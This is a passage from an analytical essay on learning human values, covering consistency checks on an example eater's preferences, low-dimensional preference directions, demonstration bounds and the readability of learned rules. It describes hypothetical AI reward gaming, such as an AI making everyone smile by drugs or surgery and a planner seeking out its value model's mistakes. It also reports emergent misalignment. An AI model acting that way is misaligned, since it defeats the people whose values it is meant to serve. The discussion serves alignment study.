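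The simulated users also had no biases for the method to separate from their preferences. Applied to Clara, the consistency check could easily make things worse. Suppose the method has data on two meals at home and two at work, and is evaluating two parts of a description.

| Part of the description | Cake at home (two meals) | Salad at work (two meals) | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likes cake at home" | +2, +2 | 0, 0 | 1 | keep |
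| "wants to eat healthily" | −2, −2 | +2, +2 | 0 | delete |

The check removes accidents because they don't recur, but Clara's lapses do, so it keeps them and deletes the value they conflict with. A language model might avoid this by assuming that people often fail to eat as well as they want to, but that assumption isn't in the record of her meals.

### Few directions do not make a short description

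A language model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular combination of changes to those numbers. Researchers have found that a few directions often account for much of what a model has learned about preferences. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* takes this as a sign that human values may be simple enough to learn. Like the argument from the genome, it assumes that evolution could shape human motivation only through a few narrow channels.

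The post cites *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which split a model's learned preferences into 2048 directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. Of the first 100 directions, most of those that predicted preferences well came before the 40th. The post also cites *Alignment is Localized*, which found that four components, which accounted for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training.

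To show why this matters, the post uses a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on how many demonstrations an AI needs from a person. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where ε is the loss the AI may incur, δ is the chance of failure and γ is the discount factor. With the post's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers:

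| Number of features | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1000 | 212 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that complex values would need at least 20 billion samples, which would be hopeless, while simple ones might be learnable. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and a smaller number may also be enough, so it can't show that learning complex values is impossible. It also doesn't describe human learning very well, since people can learn a friend's tastes in food from far fewer than a million meals.

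The bound also applies only to doing nearly as well as the demonstrator, which an AI could do for Clara by leaving her diet unchanged. And someone has to supply the k features before the AI can learn their weights. A feature such as "the life belongs to somebody conscious" would add only one to k, but its definition could be very long.

A commenter made a similar objection to inferring that a concept is simple because a model represents it with a direction. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the information about elephants. In a model with eight billion parameters, a direction might have about 4000 numbers and take up 8 kilobytes, while the whole model takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, about a million times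 as much.

Another participant answered that 8 gigabytes is still a limit, because any decent approximation of goodness the model has must fit in that space along with everything else it knows. This is a sensible upper bound, but 8 gigabytes is about ten times the size of the human genome and far too much for anyone to read.

The number of directions also depends on which cases the data include. If people compare dinners that differ only in price, taste and healthiness, three directions will explain all their choices. None of the dinners is poisonous, so the analysis won't find a direction for poison, even though everyone in the study would care more about poison than price.

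Rare differences have much the same problem. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1 and differs by one unit in every pair, while another has a weight of 10 but differs by one unit in only one pair in 10,000. Their contributions to the average squared difference in value are

1² × 1 = 1 and 10² × 1/10,000 = 0.01

so an analysis that ranks features by variance would place the second far below the first, even though people care about it ten times as much. An AI that was free to redesign dinners could make the rare difference common.

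Emergent misalignment is more striking evidence that models have a general idea of good and bad. Training a model to write bad code also led it to give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and one or a few directions inside the model often controlled the change. A commenter suggested that training a model to behave well in many respects might spread in the same way. These results make it more plausible that there is a short way to refer to human values inside a trained model, but they are much weaker evidence about how long the values themselves would be if someone wrote them out.

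The post proposes testing its claim by asking people a growing number of questions about their values and measuring how well their answers predict their answers to further questions. If about ten dimensions are enough, the gains in accuracy should fall off after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would apply to the questions in the study, but it couldn't rule out a distinction that none of them tested.

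### Trusting a rule that nobody can read

All of these learned rules face Yudkowsky's objection that a rule has to be compact and readable before people can trust it outside the tests. Suppose training produces his example, "something good just happened if the humans smiled", and it passes all 10,000 tests because in every test people smile exactly when something good happens. We can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000, but only for cases like those in the tests, where the AI had no means of producing smiles directly. An AI with access to drugs or surgery could make everybody smile permanently, and the tests would not have revealed this problem.

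Even without such a change, the assurance is weaker than it sounds. An AI that makes a million decisions a day could fail on about 300 of them and still be within the limit.

The best argument for compact rules is that people can check them by reading them. A reviewer who saw the word "smiled" in a one-line rule would probably reject it in seconds without running any tests, but couldn't read the same rule if it were spread over eight billion numbers. This argument would apply even if a learned rule scored better on every test.

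However, a compact, readable rule isn't necessarily safe, because people can understand every symbol in it and still not foresee what a powerful AI would do with it. Kosoy's score fits on one line, but it takes some arithmetic to discover that it can treat a regular lapse of attention as a desire.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that people can examine a trained model in other ways. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant argued that AIs are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number inside them. Another answered that developers can have access to the numbers without understanding how they produce an answer. Interpretability researchers are trying to provide that understanding, and the work on directions has made some progress.

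But interpretability can miss the same cases that the tests miss. To find a direction for "something good happened", researchers first label examples as good or bad. If people smile in all the good examples and none of the bad ones, the direction may represent smiling. Researchers could check by showing the model someone who smiles because of a drug, but only if they think of that case. If they had a readable rule, seeing the word "smiled" in it would make them think of it.

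Language might partly substitute for a compact rule. A participant suggested forcing an AI to reason through text, so that people could read its thoughts. Yudkowsky, who considers deep learning incredibly opaque and therefore bad news for alignment, saw a little hope in this. It would work only if the sentences were essential to the AI's thinking, and he said ensuring this wouldn't be trivial.

PROSE partly does this by writing down what it has inferred, so a user can delete "use archaic language" if it's wrong. The user can check the inferred values but not the rule that produced them, which stays inside the language model. This suits preferences about emails, which fit in a few lines, but a full description of human values would probably be too long for anyone to check.

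People may also be able to trust a model without understanding it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would when given images designed to fool them, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data. It suggests that AIs with strange motivations might be similar. But it also says that relying on such motivations to stop AIs smarter than humans from seeking power would be extremely dangerous, and expresses the hope that if people ever had to rely on them, they would move on quickly.

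The comparison with classifiers is reassuring mainly for weak systems. An AI that searches for plans its value model will rate highly is in effect looking for the model's mistakes, whereas ordinary photographs aren't chosen to fool a classifier.

Another person discussing Barnett's post thought testing could keep up as models grow, because researchers can try a technique on small models first, then on gradually larger ones. This would help if failures appear gradually and people can recognise them. It would help less with plans too complicated for people to evaluate, and a learned rule would matter most for those plans.

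### Where the assumptions enter

A learned rule also needs normative assumptions, because many rules fit the data and these assumptions determine which one training produces. The essayist who compared Armstrong's plan to image recognition illustrated this in the later discussion with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout helps because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and the boundaries people care about usually are smooth, so using it builds in knowledge people already had about the world. Likewise, the information that picks out "human values" from everything a model could learn about humans has to come from somewhere, and the essayist thought supplying it would be hard and complicated.

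It enters partly through the choice of raters. Suppose developers are training a model to recognise mistakes and need a label for Clara's cake. Clara may say at the table that it's exactly what she wants, then call it a mistake the next morning. A panel of nutritionists might agree that it was a mistake, while pastry chefs might not. Training would work equally well on any of these labels, and the model's accuracy at predicting them wouldn't show which were right.

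The format of the feedback also matters. In the older benchmark that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues criticised, a simulated user edited a draft only if it was unsatisfactory, so a draft that matched 65% of the user's preferences could look the same as one that matched all of them. When users did edit, the draft influenced what they wrote. The new benchmark has users write their own version from scratch, which removes both problems but takes more effort from the user. A developer who treats an unedited draft as approved is making an assumption about people, even if it appears only in the interface design.

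A language model learns many more assumptions from its training text. If someone describes Clara's diet to a chatbot, it will probably say that she cares about her health and slips at home. The model learned to interpret her this way from many people's remarks about their own and each other's lapses, not from a rule that a programmer wrote, so it comes close to following the short instruction to interpret Clara as her friends would.

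This improves on a program that has only a record of her meals. But most of the people who wrote the text don't know Clara, and they may share the common prejudice that anyone who eats cake regularly must regret it. If Clara is happy with her cake, the chatbot's interpretation is wrong, and more text by the same kinds of people would only increase the chatbot's confidence in it.
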